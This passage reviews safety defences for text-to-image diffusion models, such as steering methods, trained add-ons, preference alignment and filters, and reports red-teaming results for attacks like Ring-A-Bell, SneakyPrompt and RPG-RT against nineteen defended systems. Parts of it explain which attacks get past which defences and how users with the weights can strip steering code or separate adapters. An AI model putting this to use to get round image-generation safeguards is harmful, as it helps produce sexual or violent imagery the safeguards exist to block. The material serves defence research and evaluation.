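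5. During those steps, the program also weakens coarse features in the latent that the new embeddings have amplified.

If the unsafe direction is (1, 0), the third step changes a token at (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6). In the previous section's example, (0.8, 0.6) was a harmless concept that overlapped with the forbidden word. If SAFREE flags such a concept, that concept also loses most of its embedding.

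Yoon and colleagues tested nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

| | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.8 | 98.7 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 69.7 |
| SLD, medium | 14.2 | 93.4 | 64.6 | 94.2 | 64.8 |
| SLD, max | 11.5 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 47.9 |
| SAFREE | 3.4 | 38.4 | 11.4 | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| UCE | 10.3 | 66.7 | 33.1 | 86.7 | 43.0 |
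| RECE | 6.4 | 38.1 | 13.4 | 67.5 | 65.5 |

SLD does little against attack prompts, even at its max setting. SAFREE performs about as well as RECE, a weight edit, in the first four columns and much better in the last. But the last column may mix tests of different difficulty. RECE's 65.5% matches the figure Gong and colleagues reported, while UCE's 43.0% is far below the 79.6% they reported.

Both steering methods, SLD and SAFREE, slow down generation. On the same graphics card, a picture took 9.8 seconds with either method and 6.8 seconds with UCE. For SLD, the 45% increase is roughly as expected, since each step needs three noise predictions instead of two.

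SAFREE also changes harmless pictures more than the weight edit UCE does. In a test of removing Van Gogh's style, pictures in other painters' styles moved further from the originals with SAFREE (a perceptual distance, LPIPS, of 0.31) than with UCE (0.05). GPT-4o identified these other styles with 85% accuracy for SAFREE and 98% for UCE. SAFREE was better at removing Van Gogh's style, though, which GPT-4o still identified in 35% of its pictures, compared with 95% of UCE's.

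SAFREE needs no retraining for a new generator. It reduced the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack from 53% to 24% on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and from 65% to 43% on Stable Diffusion 3.

### Trained additions to a frozen model

SLD and SAFREE involve no training. Other defences train new parts and attach them to a generator whose own weights stay frozen. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, built SafePatch, a second network that runs beside the U-Net and adds a correction to its noise estimate:

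ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, c) + S_φ(z_t, t, c, s)

The added network S_φ starts as a copy of the first half of the U-Net. The input s is an instruction such as "Add clothes to the person", which a language model writes from a template. The layers that connect the copy to the U-Net start at zero, so SafePatch has no effect before training.

To make the training data, a language model rewrote unsafe prompts, changing only the offending words, and the generator made pictures from the rewritten prompts. The team kept the pictures that passed checks by automatic detectors, a vision-language model and human reviewers. SafePatch then learned the correction that leads from the unsafe prompt to the safe picture. The team also trained it on ordinary captioned photographs so that it would add nothing when the prompt is harmless.

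On I2P, SafePatch reduced the share of flagged pictures from 27% to 7%, compared with 12% for SLD and 20% for ESD. It hardly affected everyday pictures, with an FID of 24.9 compared with 25.2 for the undefended model. SLD at its max setting raised the FID to 36.5, a much larger increase than its own developers had measured. SafePatch also reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 81% to 6% for nudity and from 96% to 24% for violence. SLD did better against SneakyPrompt, limiting its success rate to 3%, compared with 9% for SafePatch.

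SafePatch needs extra memory for the added network and extra computation at every step, and each generator needs its own patch. Training takes 25,000 iterations by default, which the team ran on two graphics cards.

PromptSafe adds much less. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, used a soft prompt, a learned vector that the program places in front of the embeddings of the user's words. GPT-4o rewrote unsafe prompts into safe ones, which gave 572 pairs after filtering. For each pair, training compares three noise predictions: ε_unsafe for the unsafe prompt, ε_safe for its rewrite, and ε_soft for the unsafe prompt with the soft prompt in front. It minimises

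max(0, ‖ε_soft − ε_safe‖² − ‖ε_soft − ε_unsafe‖² + M)

This term is zero once ε_soft is closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one by a margin M. A second term in the objective keeps the soft prompt from changing the predictions for the safe rewrites.

At generation time, a small classifier called a gate gives the user's prompt a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the learned vector by this score, so a harmless prompt gets almost no correction. Jing and colleagues trained one vector for each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing content) and used all four together.

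PromptSafe reduced the average share of unsafe pictures from 38.2% to 2.4%, compared with 11.1% for UCE and 6.2% for PromptGuard, an earlier soft prompt with fixed strength. Generating a picture took 0.58 seconds with or without PromptSafe, because a few extra vectors add almost no computation.

Removing the gate reduced quality in a test on sexual content, lowering the CLIP score from 26.3 to 22.6. But with the gate, PromptSafe shares a weakness with prompt filters, because a prompt that the classifier misjudges gets too little correction. The team's own attack on the gate weakened the defence.

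### Why one unsafe direction is not enough

SLD puts 20 kinds of content into one text, and SAFREE puts all its unsafe phrases into one subspace. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested whether pooling works by giving SLD different texts to avoid. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the share of harmful pictures:

| Text to avoid | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
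|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| "Sexual content" | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| "Violence" | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| "Hate" | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

When its safety text matched the category of harm in the prompt, SLD blocked almost all harmful pictures. On sexual prompts, combining all the categories removed most of this effect, and steering away from "hate" was worse than no steering. The team attributes the loss to safety directions that differ between categories and partly cancel when combined. On violent prompts, the loss from combining categories was much smaller.

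In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) examined the same assumption in the text encoder. They wrote 30 unsafe phrases for each of seven categories, and harmless phrases for comparison, then asked whether one subspace could cover all the unsafe phrases.

The subspaces for different unsafe categories overlapped no more than those for unrelated harmless topics, whereas the subspaces for groups of dog breeds overlapped clearly. A subspace built from six of the seven unsafe categories captured far less of the seventh than of those six, and adding more dimensions did not close the gap.

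This may be because almost every phrase adds a direction of its own, so a defence that removes only a few shared directions will miss many of them. The effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a set of vectors fills, was about 22 for the 30 phrases of a single category and 187 for all 210 phrases together.

Projecting out the unsafe subspace disturbs harmless prompts, and the damage grows with the number of dimensions removed. Harmless prompts on topics close to unsafe ones, such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical conflicts, were disturbed more than others. A simple classifier trained to separate unsafe phrases from ordinary ones recognised 94.5% of unsafe phrases it had not seen before, but it also flagged 27% of harmless phrases on these neighbouring topics, compared with 3.4% of other harmless phrases.

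This analysis applies most directly to SAFREE, which works on text embeddings. SLD takes its safety direction from the denoising network, and the evidence for that case comes from the test by Xiang and colleagues.

Park and colleagues' own defence, CALM, replaces the single subspace with pairs of matching unsafe and harmless phrases. It compares each prompt with the pairs and selects at most three categories in which the prompt is closer to the unsafe side. If it finds none, it changes nothing; otherwise, it moves only the offending tokens, just far enough to reach the harmless side. It makes a similar correction to the noise prediction during the first 30% of the denoising steps.

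On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the Ring-A-Bell attack had a success rate of 8% against CALM, 28% against SAFREE and 65% against SLD. The rates for the MMA-Diffusion attack were 18%, 60% and 94%. CALM's FID on everyday captions was 24.7, compared with 24.5 with no defence. CALM was less effective on FLUX.1, where it reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 73% to 43%, while SAFREE had almost no effect (72%). Park and colleagues describe CALM as one layer of protection and say that attacks designed with knowledge of its phrase pairs remain a harder problem.

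*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adjusts the embedding using an external safety function, such as an image classifier, rather than fixed phrases. A classifier can detect visual signs that a text description would miss, but the quality of the function limits the defence. The method is also slow, taking 17.7 seconds per picture in Park and colleagues' test, compared with 7.7 for CALM and 5.5 for the undefended model.

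Another remedy keeps SLD or SAFREE and controls when it acts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) checks at each step whether a proposed correction points away from the unsafe content and whether it conflicts with the rest of the prompt. It then applies the correction fully, applies it in a form that better preserves the rest of the prompt, or adds nothing. It reduced the success rate of the MMA-Diffusion attack from 88% to 17% when added to SLD, and from 60% to 17% when added to SAFREE. In both cases, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell slightly on everyday captions, by about 0.6.

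*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* steers separate regions of the picture towards specific replacements, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". It also points out that tests of any strong steering method can mislead, because NudeNet and Q16 often count a picture as safe when the steering has reduced it to noise.

### Who can leave the added step out

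The main objection to steering, which Gandikota and colleagues raised when they introduced ESD, is that anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. This is also true of trained additions, since a user who leaves out the SafePatch network or PromptSafe's vectors gets the original model back, just as they would by leaving out SLD's safety term or SAFREE's projection.

Steering code can also help someone make unsafe pictures. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing SLD's guidance could make an image generator produce mainly inappropriate content.

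The usual reply is that most users of a hosted service don't have access to the weights. Meng and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can only send prompts to an online model. The company can also change a list of unsafe terms without retraining the model, and apply different settings to different users. Schramowski and colleagues suggest weaker settings for a professional artist than for a small child. Yoon and colleagues mention people with post-traumatic stress disorder, who may want to avoid pictures that others find harmless.

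The reply depends on the company keeping the defence switched on. When Schramowski and colleagues tried the image generator on lexica.art, it produced, apparently without restriction, pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker would have withheld. Hosting also does not stop attacks that need only a text box. For example, MMA-Diffusion's ready-made prompts succeeded against SAFREE more than half the time.

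### Where removal ends and steering begins

A practical way to tell removal from steering is to run the generator's own weights with standard code, without anything the defence added. If the generator then produces the concept when a prompt names it, the defence was steering. After a successful removal, producing the concept requires an attack or further training.

Whether a defence needs training is separate from whether it changes the generator's weights. Yoon and colleagues list UCE and RECE as "training-free" because a formula computes the edit, but both change the weights. SafePatch and PromptSafe need training but leave the generator's weights unchanged.

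Removing a concept can also make steering less effective, because steering relies on the model's response to the concept's name, which removal may weaken. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) added SLD and SAFREE to DUO, a model trained further to prefer safe pictures to unsafe ones. At one strength of that training, 28% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced nudity. Adding SLD left this figure unchanged, and adding SAFREE raised it to 32%.

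The team then replaced the unsafe words with an embedding of the concept, learned from unsafe pictures. Nudity fell to 1% with SLD and 4% with SAFREE, but the pictures also differed more from the original model's. Steering by name did help with violence when the earlier training had been light, raising the share of safe pictures from 19% to 58% with SLD.

Edits to the text encoder are a borderline case. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) retrains the encoder so that unsafe prompts produce the embeddings of safe ones, and the word "nudity" produces roughly the embedding of an empty prompt. The method, DES, trains in 90 seconds and does not slow down generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the average success rate of four black-box attacks from 78% to 0.5%.

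Ahn and Jung suggest that SLD and SAFREE let nudity through because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. But DES also leaves the whole U-Net unchanged and edits only the text encoder. This counts as removal if the encoder is part of the model, but a user can undo it by loading the original encoder, which for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a public version of CLIP. The choice of which part to edit matters most for a new generator. If its developer edits the U-Net before release, users have no unedited copy to download, whereas the original version of a standard text encoder is already public.

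## How published comparisons sort the same defences

Few published comparisons sort defences by whether they change the generator's weights, which can be checked by running those weights with standard code. Some sort by when the defence acts, some by which part of the model it affects, and some by whether the user gets a picture or a refusal. The same defence can therefore belong to different families in different papers, which matters because the papers' conclusions are about whole families. Filters, retraining on filtered data, and safety alignment are families that still need explaining.

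### Filters

Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses CLIP, which embeds both pictures and text. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) explains that the checker compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of unwanted concepts. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a preset threshold, the program returns a black picture. The checker looks for sexual content, so a service that also wants to block gore or protected cartoon characters needs another defence.

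Among prompt filters, Latent Guard adds a small trained layer on top of a frozen text encoder and blocks prompts that are too close to a forbidden concept. GuardT2I deals with attack prompts, which are often ungrammatical strings that contain no forbidden word. A language model first turns the string into ordinary language, and then a word list and a classifier check the result. POSI, which Zhang and colleagues also count as an external safeguard, rewrites a malicious prompt into a safe one instead of refusing it, so the user still gets a picture.

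Alibaba AAIG (2026) point out in *InGuard* that prompt classifiers in live services tend to use small language models, which limits their accuracy. An image filter can act only after the generator has finished, so every blocked picture wastes a full run. Filters also block some harmless pictures.

### Retraining on filtered data

Stable Diffusion 2.1 is the usual example of this family. Chen and colleagues write that the developers of GLIDE, another text-to-image model, went further and removed every training picture that contained people. A filter that broad should prevent most nudity, but it presumably also leaves the model unable to draw people.

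A narrower filter lets some unsafe pictures through. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlignGuard* that huge web collections such as LAION-5B still contain unsafe or illegal pictures despite filtering, and that full control is nearly impossible. They therefore leave the original training alone and train the finished model further.

### Safety alignment with pairs of pictures

This further training uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models. It trains the model on pairs of pictures, each with a preferred picture x⁺ and a rejected picture x⁻. In safety work, the preferred picture is the safe one.

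Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, derive the objective from a reward r that scores pictures. The probability that x⁺ wins against x⁻ is

P(x⁺ wins) = σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻))

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Training should raise the reward without moving the model far from the original. The model that strikes this balance best satisfies

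r(x) = β · log[P_new(x) / P_old(x)] + constant

where β sets how strongly the objective discourages departures from the original. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so nobody has to train a separate reward model.

A diffusion model's probability for a whole picture is out of reach, as it was in the derivation of ESD. The method therefore uses the denoising error instead, since a model that finds a picture likely also tends to estimate the noise in it well. Let L(x) be the error of the model in training and L_ref(x) the error of a frozen copy of the original. The loss for one pair is

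−log σ(−β · {[L(x⁺) − L_ref(x⁺)] − [L(x⁻) − L_ref(x⁻)]})

(Here β also absorbs two factors that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes out separately: the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level.)

Suppose the original model has an error of 0.10 on both pictures and β = 50. Before training, both brackets are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training lowers the error on the safe picture to 0.08 and raises the error on the unsafe one to 0.14, the braces contain −0.02 − 0.04 = −0.06, and the loss falls to −log σ(3), or about 0.05.

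The loss depends only on the difference between the two brackets, so errors of 0.12 and 0.18 would also give 0.05, even though the model would then be worse at both pictures than when it started. An objective of this kind therefore needs something to protect the model's ordinary abilities, and both safety methods built on it add a term to do this.

**SafetyDPO**, which Liu and colleagues have since renamed AlignGuard, builds its training pairs by rewriting prompts. A language model wrote unsafe prompts covering 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, then removed the harmful element from each prompt, changing as little else as possible. The image generator drew one picture from each version. Training teaches the generator to prefer the safe picture when it receives the unsafe prompt. The protective term applies the same loss to the same two pictures with the safe prompt, so that the generator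 keeps following harmless requests.

The training freezes the original weights and learns a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes that a developer can store separately or merge into the model. Liu and colleagues trained one adapter per category. For Stable Diffusion, each took about two hours on one graphics card. To combine the adapters, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through each one. For each neuron, the merged adapter keeps the version from the category that most often gave the strongest response.

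On the team's own test prompts, a single adapter trained on everything left 16% to 22% of pictures unsafe, depending on the category, while the merged adapter left 4% to 9%. Adapters also worked outside their own category: the one for hate reduced unsafe pictures on sexual prompts from 54% to 11%. Liu and colleagues suggest that categories share visual features. Scenes of violence and of self-harm, for example, often contain blood. By contrast, when Xiang and colleagues steered SLD away from "hate", results on sexual prompts got slightly worse.

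The choice of preferred picture also matters. The team tried a black picture and a warning sign as visual equivalents of the refusals that language models usually learn to give to harmful requests. With the black picture, 21% of the results were still unsafe, and with the warning sign 16%, compared with 7% for the matching safe picture.

On I2P, SafetyDPO reduced the share of flagged pictures from 36% to 11%, compared with 19% for SLD, 25% for ESD-u and 30% for UCE. This comparison somewhat favours SafetyDPO, because the team gave the other methods only the seven category names after they collapsed when given all 723 concepts. That collapse is also evidence for the team's main claim that preference training scales to more concepts than earlier methods do. The effect of more training data is less clear, since unsafe pictures made up 10% of the results with a tenth of the data, 17% with half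 of it and 7% with all of it.

**DUO** makes its training pairs by editing pictures. It generates an unsafe picture, adds noise, and then denoises it while steering away from a word such as "naked" and towards one such as "dressed". The noise removes detail but leaves the rough layout, so the two pictures share a pose and background and differ mainly in the concept. Park, Yun and colleagues also tried swapping words in the prompt, which is close to what SafetyDPO does, but this often changed unrelated parts of the picture, so the pairs didn't isolate the concept the model should forget.

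DUO also trains LoRA adapters, but it does not change the cross-attention layers, so that the removal depends as little as possible on the prompt's wording. Park, Yun and colleagues argue that removing a word such as "nudity" leaves many synonyms and indirect expressions that lead to the same picture. Their protective term penalises any change in what the model predicts for pure noise. Violence proved too varied for one adapter, so they trained separate adapters for blood, suffering, guns and horror, then merged the four.

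DUO and SafetyDPO thus apply the same basic loss to the same kind of adapter. Park, Yun and colleagues nevertheless describe DUO as concept unlearning, while Liu and colleagues describe SafetyDPO as safety alignment.

### Six defences in five groupings

Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, sort nineteen defended systems into detection, removal, safety alignment and multiple defences. Chen and colleagues group defences by the stage at which they are applied: dataset cleaning, parameter fine-tuning or post-hoc correction. Kim and Qi distinguish fine-tuning, closed-form editing and intervention at inference time, while the model is generating a picture.

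Xie and colleagues classify each method by the part of the model it acts on, how it finds the change to make, and the kind of concept it targets. The InGuard team separates enhancement, which aims to give the user a safe picture, from detection, which identifies risky prompts or pictures. It then divides enhancement into training-time and inference-time methods.

The table shows how the published comparisons classify six defences. For Xie and colleagues, it shows the category on the first axis of their classification. A dash means that the written classification does not assign the defence to a category.

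| | Cao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kim and Qi | Xie and colleagues | *InGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Removal | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Cross-attention (ESD-x), U-Net (ESD-u) | Enhancement, training-time |
| SLD | Removal | Post-hoc correction | Inference-time | – | Enhancement, inference-time |
| SAFREE | Removal | – | Inference-time | – | Enhancement, inference-time |
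| DUO | Removal | – | – | Cross-attention | – |
| SafetyDPO | Safety alignment | – | – | U-Net | – |
| Safety checker | Detection | Post-hoc correction | – | Text encoder | Detection |

Only ESD appears in all five comparisons. The mismatch that matters most is in how they use the word "removal". Cao and colleagues list eight systems under it, but four of them (two settings of SLD, negative prompts and SAFREE) change no weights. They are using the word broadly, and a reader who takes it to mean only weight edits will credit or blame those edits for results that come partly from steering.

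Liu and colleagues put SLD under concept removal in their survey of earlier work, but in the same paper's experiments they class it as a method for "safe image generation" and count only ESD and UCE as concept erasure.

Cao and colleagues also separate DUO from SafetyDPO, although both apply preference optimisation to pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. The labels seem to follow the names the developers chose. In their introduction, Cao and colleagues instead describe attacks on removal defences as attacks on "safety-aligned or guided models", which would put DUO, SafetyDPO and SLD in the same group.

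DUO and SafetyDPO share an objective, but putting them in one family would group defences that differ in robustness. In the same paper's tests for nudity, the Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded 18% of the time against DUO and 72% of the time against SafetyDPO. The two methods also differ in their pairs, their protective terms and the concepts they cover.

The safety alignment group also mixes different kinds of entry. SafetyDPO is a defence added to an existing model, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 are complete models. Chen and colleagues put version 2.1 under dataset cleaning, which is what its developers did. If the group as a whole does badly under attack, readers can't tell from that result whether filtered data or preference training is the cause.

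In their survey, Xie and colleagues classify some defences in ways that are hard to justify. They discuss DUO among the cross-attention methods, although its developers deliberately left the cross-attention layers untrained. They also place the safety checker at the level of the text encoder, presumably because it compares CLIP embeddings, but the checker examines the finished image, and they themselves write that such filters work on the output.

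Filters are also hard to place in Kim and Qi's scheme, which has no category for them. Kim and Qi group GuardT2I with SLD and SAFREE as an inference-time method, and Latent Guard with ESD as a fine-tuning method. They describe Latent Guard as fine-tuning the CLIP text encoder, but Zhang and colleagues say that it keeps the encoder frozen and trains only the added layer. Zhang and colleagues classify both GuardT2I and Latent Guard as safeguards outside the model.

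Chen and colleagues group the safety checker with SLD, while the InGuard team separates them. Both choices are reasonable, because a user with the code can switch off either defence, but SLD returns an altered picture while the checker returns none. "Post-hoc" is an awkward name for SLD, which acts during generation.

### What each grouping is good for

The schemes of Kim and Qi and of Chen and colleagues work best for estimating how much computation and data a defence needs. Kim and Qi distinguish between training runs, one-off calculations and work done for each picture. Chen and colleagues record whether a fine-tuning method needs only text, as ESD and UCE do, or pictures too. By these criteria, DUO and SafetyDPO would both count as fine-tuning methods that need pictures. Training SafetyDPO on its seven categories takes about 14 hours on one graphics card, plus the time to generate the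 training pairs.

Zhang and colleagues divide defences into external and internal safeguards, a useful distinction because the two require different access to the model. Anyone who runs a service around a closed model can add an external safeguard. An internal one requires access to the model's parameters or intermediate features, which is why all the internal methods in their survey use Stable Diffusion.

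The same division is less helpful for predicting who can remove a defence, because SLD is internal but easy to remove. For SafetyDPO, ease of removal depends on how the developer packages the adapter. A user can leave out an adapter that comes as a separate file, as with steering code. Merging it into the model's weights makes the defence behave more like a weight edit, and Liu and colleagues note that the alignment is then hard to reverse. None of the five groupings records how the adapter is packaged.

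Xie and colleagues say the most about **expected weaknesses**. In their account, changes to the text encoder need little computation and are easy to transfer, but they are sensitive to paraphrases and attack prompts. Changes deep in the U-Net suppress a concept more strongly, but they need more computation and sometimes reduce picture quality.

Their detailed ratings deserve less trust. Two tables in the survey each rate the same twelve combinations of level and technique for both effectiveness and how well the model keeps its other abilities. The tables disagree on six of the twelve. For instance, loss-based training of the U-Net is "moderate" on both counts in one table, but "high" for effectiveness and "low-moderate" for preserving other abilities in the other. The ratings are qualitative and no common experiment supports them, so they are best read as rough expectations to test.

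The division between enhancement and detection suits product designers because it shows what the user gets back. A refusal is a poor response to a borderline request that the system could have turned into an acceptable picture. The scheme used by Cao and colleagues suits their purpose of testing systems from the outside. An outsider can often tell a filter from a removal defence, because the filter refuses and the removal defence returns a harmless picture, but cannot tell removal from safety alignment.

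Park, Yun and colleagues propose grouping defences into four families: dataset filtering, concept unlearning, guidance during generation, and screening of finished pictures. This grouping separates weight edits, steering and image filters, and SafetyDPO would fall under unlearning with DUO and ESD. It has no obvious place for prompt filters such as GuardT2I, but it avoids most of the mismatches in the table. They add that the four families have different limitations and that developers can combine them.

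### How services combine families

Commercial services combine these defences. Liu and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's 2023 system card (a safety document) for its image generator DALL·E 3 among other sources, list three common measures in closed commercial generators: lists of banned words, a language model that processes the prompt, and analysis of the finished picture. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI says it also filtered unsafe content during DALL·E 3's training and trained separate classifiers for several themes, such as pornography and violence. On this account, DALL·E 3 combines data filtering with filters around the finished model, so it would fall under two of Chen and colleagues' three families.

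Under "multiple defences", Cao and colleagues test two simpler combinations. The first pairs the safety checker with SLD's strong setting, and the second adds a text classifier to that pair, so that an unsafe picture has to get past every layer. If one layer missed 20% of unsafe requests and a second missed 20% independently, only 4% would get past both. But layers that rely on similar signals will tend to miss the same requests, so the real figure could be much closer to 20%.

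Alibaba's InGuard shows how a newer design might arrange the layers. It is a research system, which the team tested on five open models, including Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX.2. It works in three stages:

1. A classifier reads the embeddings from the generator's own text encoder and grades the prompt as unsafe, risky or benign. The system refuses unsafe prompts at once and passes benign ones on unchanged.
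2. For risky prompts, the system shifts the embeddings of the risky words towards a safe subspace, much as SAFREE does but with a gradual adjustment in place of a hard threshold.
3. Partway through denoising, a detector examines an estimate of the finished latent and stops the run if it finds unsafe content.

InGuard produced safe outcomes for 97.9% to 98.8% of the team's own test prompts, which matched or exceeded a conventional arrangement with one filter before the generator and another after it. It disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than the two filters did. When its detector stopped a run, it saved at least half of the denoising steps. The team derived these realistic prompts from real pictures and did not optimise them to beat a defence, so the results do not show how InGuard would hold up against someone trying to get around it.

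## Nineteen systems under seven attacks

Comparing the safety of two families of defences requires running the same attacks against members of each. Cao and colleagues did this for nineteen systems in a May 2025 paper, which they presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Which family looks safer in their results depends on the attack and on how one groups the defences and counts successes.

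### The set-up

The team chose 95 prompts from I2P with a nudity score above 50%, and each attack changed them in its own way. Each system generated 30 pictures per original prompt from different random seeds, giving 2,850 pictures for each pairing of attack and system. A picture counted as a success for the attack if NudeNet found exposed buttocks, female breasts, genitals or an anus. Armpits and bellies, which inflate some other counts, were excluded.

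All six filters protect Stable Diffusion 1.4. They are a word list, a text classifier, GuardT2I, two image classifiers (one of which works on CLIP embeddings) and the model's own safety checker. The eight "remove-based" defences include SafeGen, which fine-tunes the model to prevent sexually explicit pictures, and AdvUnlearn, which includes attack prompts in the fine-tuning.

Six of the attacks already existed, counting two variants of P4D (K and N) separately. The seventh, the team's own RPG-RT, uses a language model that rewrites prompts and keeps learning from the tested system's responses. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. P4D does not work on the newer Stable Diffusion versions.

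| Group | System | MMA-Diffusion | P4D-K | P4D-N | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | FLIRT | RPG-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Word list | 19.86 | 28.28 | 11.86 | 29.30 | 0.74 | 34.56 | 80.98 |
| Filter | Text classifier | 6.84 | 24.56 | 9.02 | 43.12 | 1.02 | 30.00 | 63.19 |
| Filter | GuardT2I | 3.65 | 10.88 | 2.04 | 13.44 | 0.00 | 25.69 | 32.49 |
| Filter | Image classifier | 54.98 | 64.88 | 57.75 | 50.21 | 79.54 | 49.82 | 86.32 |
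| Filter | CLIP image classifier | 35.40 | 42.84 | 34.98 | 37.51 | 43.51 | 37.72 | 63.23 |
| Filter | Safety checker | 14.91 | 14.39 | 14.00 | 14.39 | 3.01 | 14.91 | 43.16 |
| Removal | SLD, strong | 24.49 | 29.93 | 31.37 | 20.60 | 72.46 | 41.93 | 76.95 |
| Removal | SLD, max | 15.72 | 18.07 | 23.93 | 12.53 | 44.88 | 26.14 | 41.15 |
| Removal | ESD | 11.16 | 29.12 | 32.14 | 8.46 | 31.05 | 13.86 | 62.91 |
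| Removal | Negative prompt | 12.56 | 15.19 | 11.16 | 9.12 | 22.04 | 15.26 | 82.98 |
| Removal | SafeGen | 22.18 | 24.74 | 3.65 | 22.98 | 29.72 | 20.88 | 55.12 |
| Removal | AdvUnlearn | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.93 | 40.35 |
| Removal | DUO | 9.65 | 6.95 | 4.63 | 11.30 | 18.42 | 12.28 | 47.05 |
| Removal | SAFREE | 16.77 | 22.39 | 17.19 | 12.98 | 64.42 | 37.02 | 95.02 |
| Alignment | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 39.02 | – | – | 33.30 | 73.72 | 51.93 | 97.85 |
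| Alignment | Stable Diffusion 3 | 17.96 | – | – | 17.96 | 60.04 | 36.14 | 97.26 |
| Alignment | SafetyDPO | 22.06 | 7.40 | 40.70 | 19.58 | 72.39 | 31.40 | 80.25 |
| Multiple | Checker + SLD | 10.33 | 14.11 | 13.56 | 14.56 | 2.11 | 12.78 | 34.17 |
| Multiple | Checker + text classifier + SLD | 1.33 | 3.78 | 3.56 | 4.78 | 0.00 | 5.67 | 13.89 |

The following rates are averages over the members of each group. Two rows split the removal group into defences that change the weights (ESD, SafeGen, AdvUnlearn and DUO) and defences that steer generation (both SLD settings, the negative prompt and SAFREE).

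| | MMA-Diffusion | P4D-K | P4D-N | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | FLIRT | RPG-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (6) | 22.6 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 32.1 | 61.6 |
| All removal (8) | 14.2 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 62.7 |
| Weight edits (4) | 11.0 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 19.9 | 12.2 | 51.4 |
| Steering (4) | 17.4 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 51.0 | 30.1 | 74.0 |
| Alignment (3) | 26.3 | – | – | 23.6 | 68.7 | 39.8 | 91.8 |

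### Filters against removal

Whether removal or filters look more robust depends on the attack. SneakyPrompt succeeds 12.3% of the time against removal and 31.3% against filters, and MMA-Diffusion, FLIRT and both versions of P4D also succeed less often against removal. Ring-A-Bell reverses the order, with 35.4% for removal and 21.3% for filters. Under RPG-RT the two families are almost level. Its mean success rate is slightly higher against removal (62.7% against 61.6%), but its median is slightly lower (59.0% against 63.2%).

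Much of the reversal probably comes from what each attack was designed to do. SneakyPrompt searches for wording that a filter accepts. Cao and colleagues note that Ring-A-Bell strengthens the unsafe meaning of a prompt, which works well against removal defences but fails to get past safety checkers. A defence family's average therefore partly measures how well the attack suits that family.

The filter average is also not representative of any individual filter. Ring-A-Bell got past the three text filters at most 1.02% of the time, but past the two image classifiers 43.51% and 79.54% of the time. Without the weaker image classifier, the average for filters would fall from 21.3% to 9.7%.

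The counting method can also reverse the order. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues report the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 30 tries. By this measure, MMA-Diffusion does better against removal (72.7% on average) than against filters (56.3%), although its success rate per picture is higher against filters. Both versions of P4D show the same reversal.

A word list always blocks or always allows a given prompt, so its failures are concentrated on the prompts it misses. Removal defences still generate a picture, which may be unsafe from one random start and safe from the next, so their failures are spread over many more prompts. MMA-Diffusion's success rates per picture are similar against the word list (19.86%) and SAFREE (16.77%), but the attack succeeded at least once on 36% of prompts against the word list and 71% against SAFREE. The per-prompt figures matter more when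 a user can try a prompt 30 times.

Adding SLD's strong setting to the safety checker gave limited extra protection against the existing attacks other than Ring-A-Bell. They succeeded 14.0% to 14.9% of the time against the checker alone and 10.3% to 14.6% of the time against both. If the two layers failed independently, MMA-Diffusion would have succeeded about 4% of the time (0.149 × 0.245) rather than 10.3%. Adding a text classifier as a third layer helped much more, cutting RPG-RT's success rate from 34% to 14%.

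These comparisons are slightly uncertain because the team may have tested the combined systems on 30 prompts instead of 95. All but one of the published rates for those systems correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 900.

### What the removal label covers

Cao and colleagues use "removal" in a broad sense that includes both weight edits and steering defences. Under Ring-A-Bell, weight edits average 19.9% and steering defences 51.0%, so the apparent weakness of removal against this attack comes mainly from steering. Weight edits alone have a lower average than filters under each of the seven attacks.

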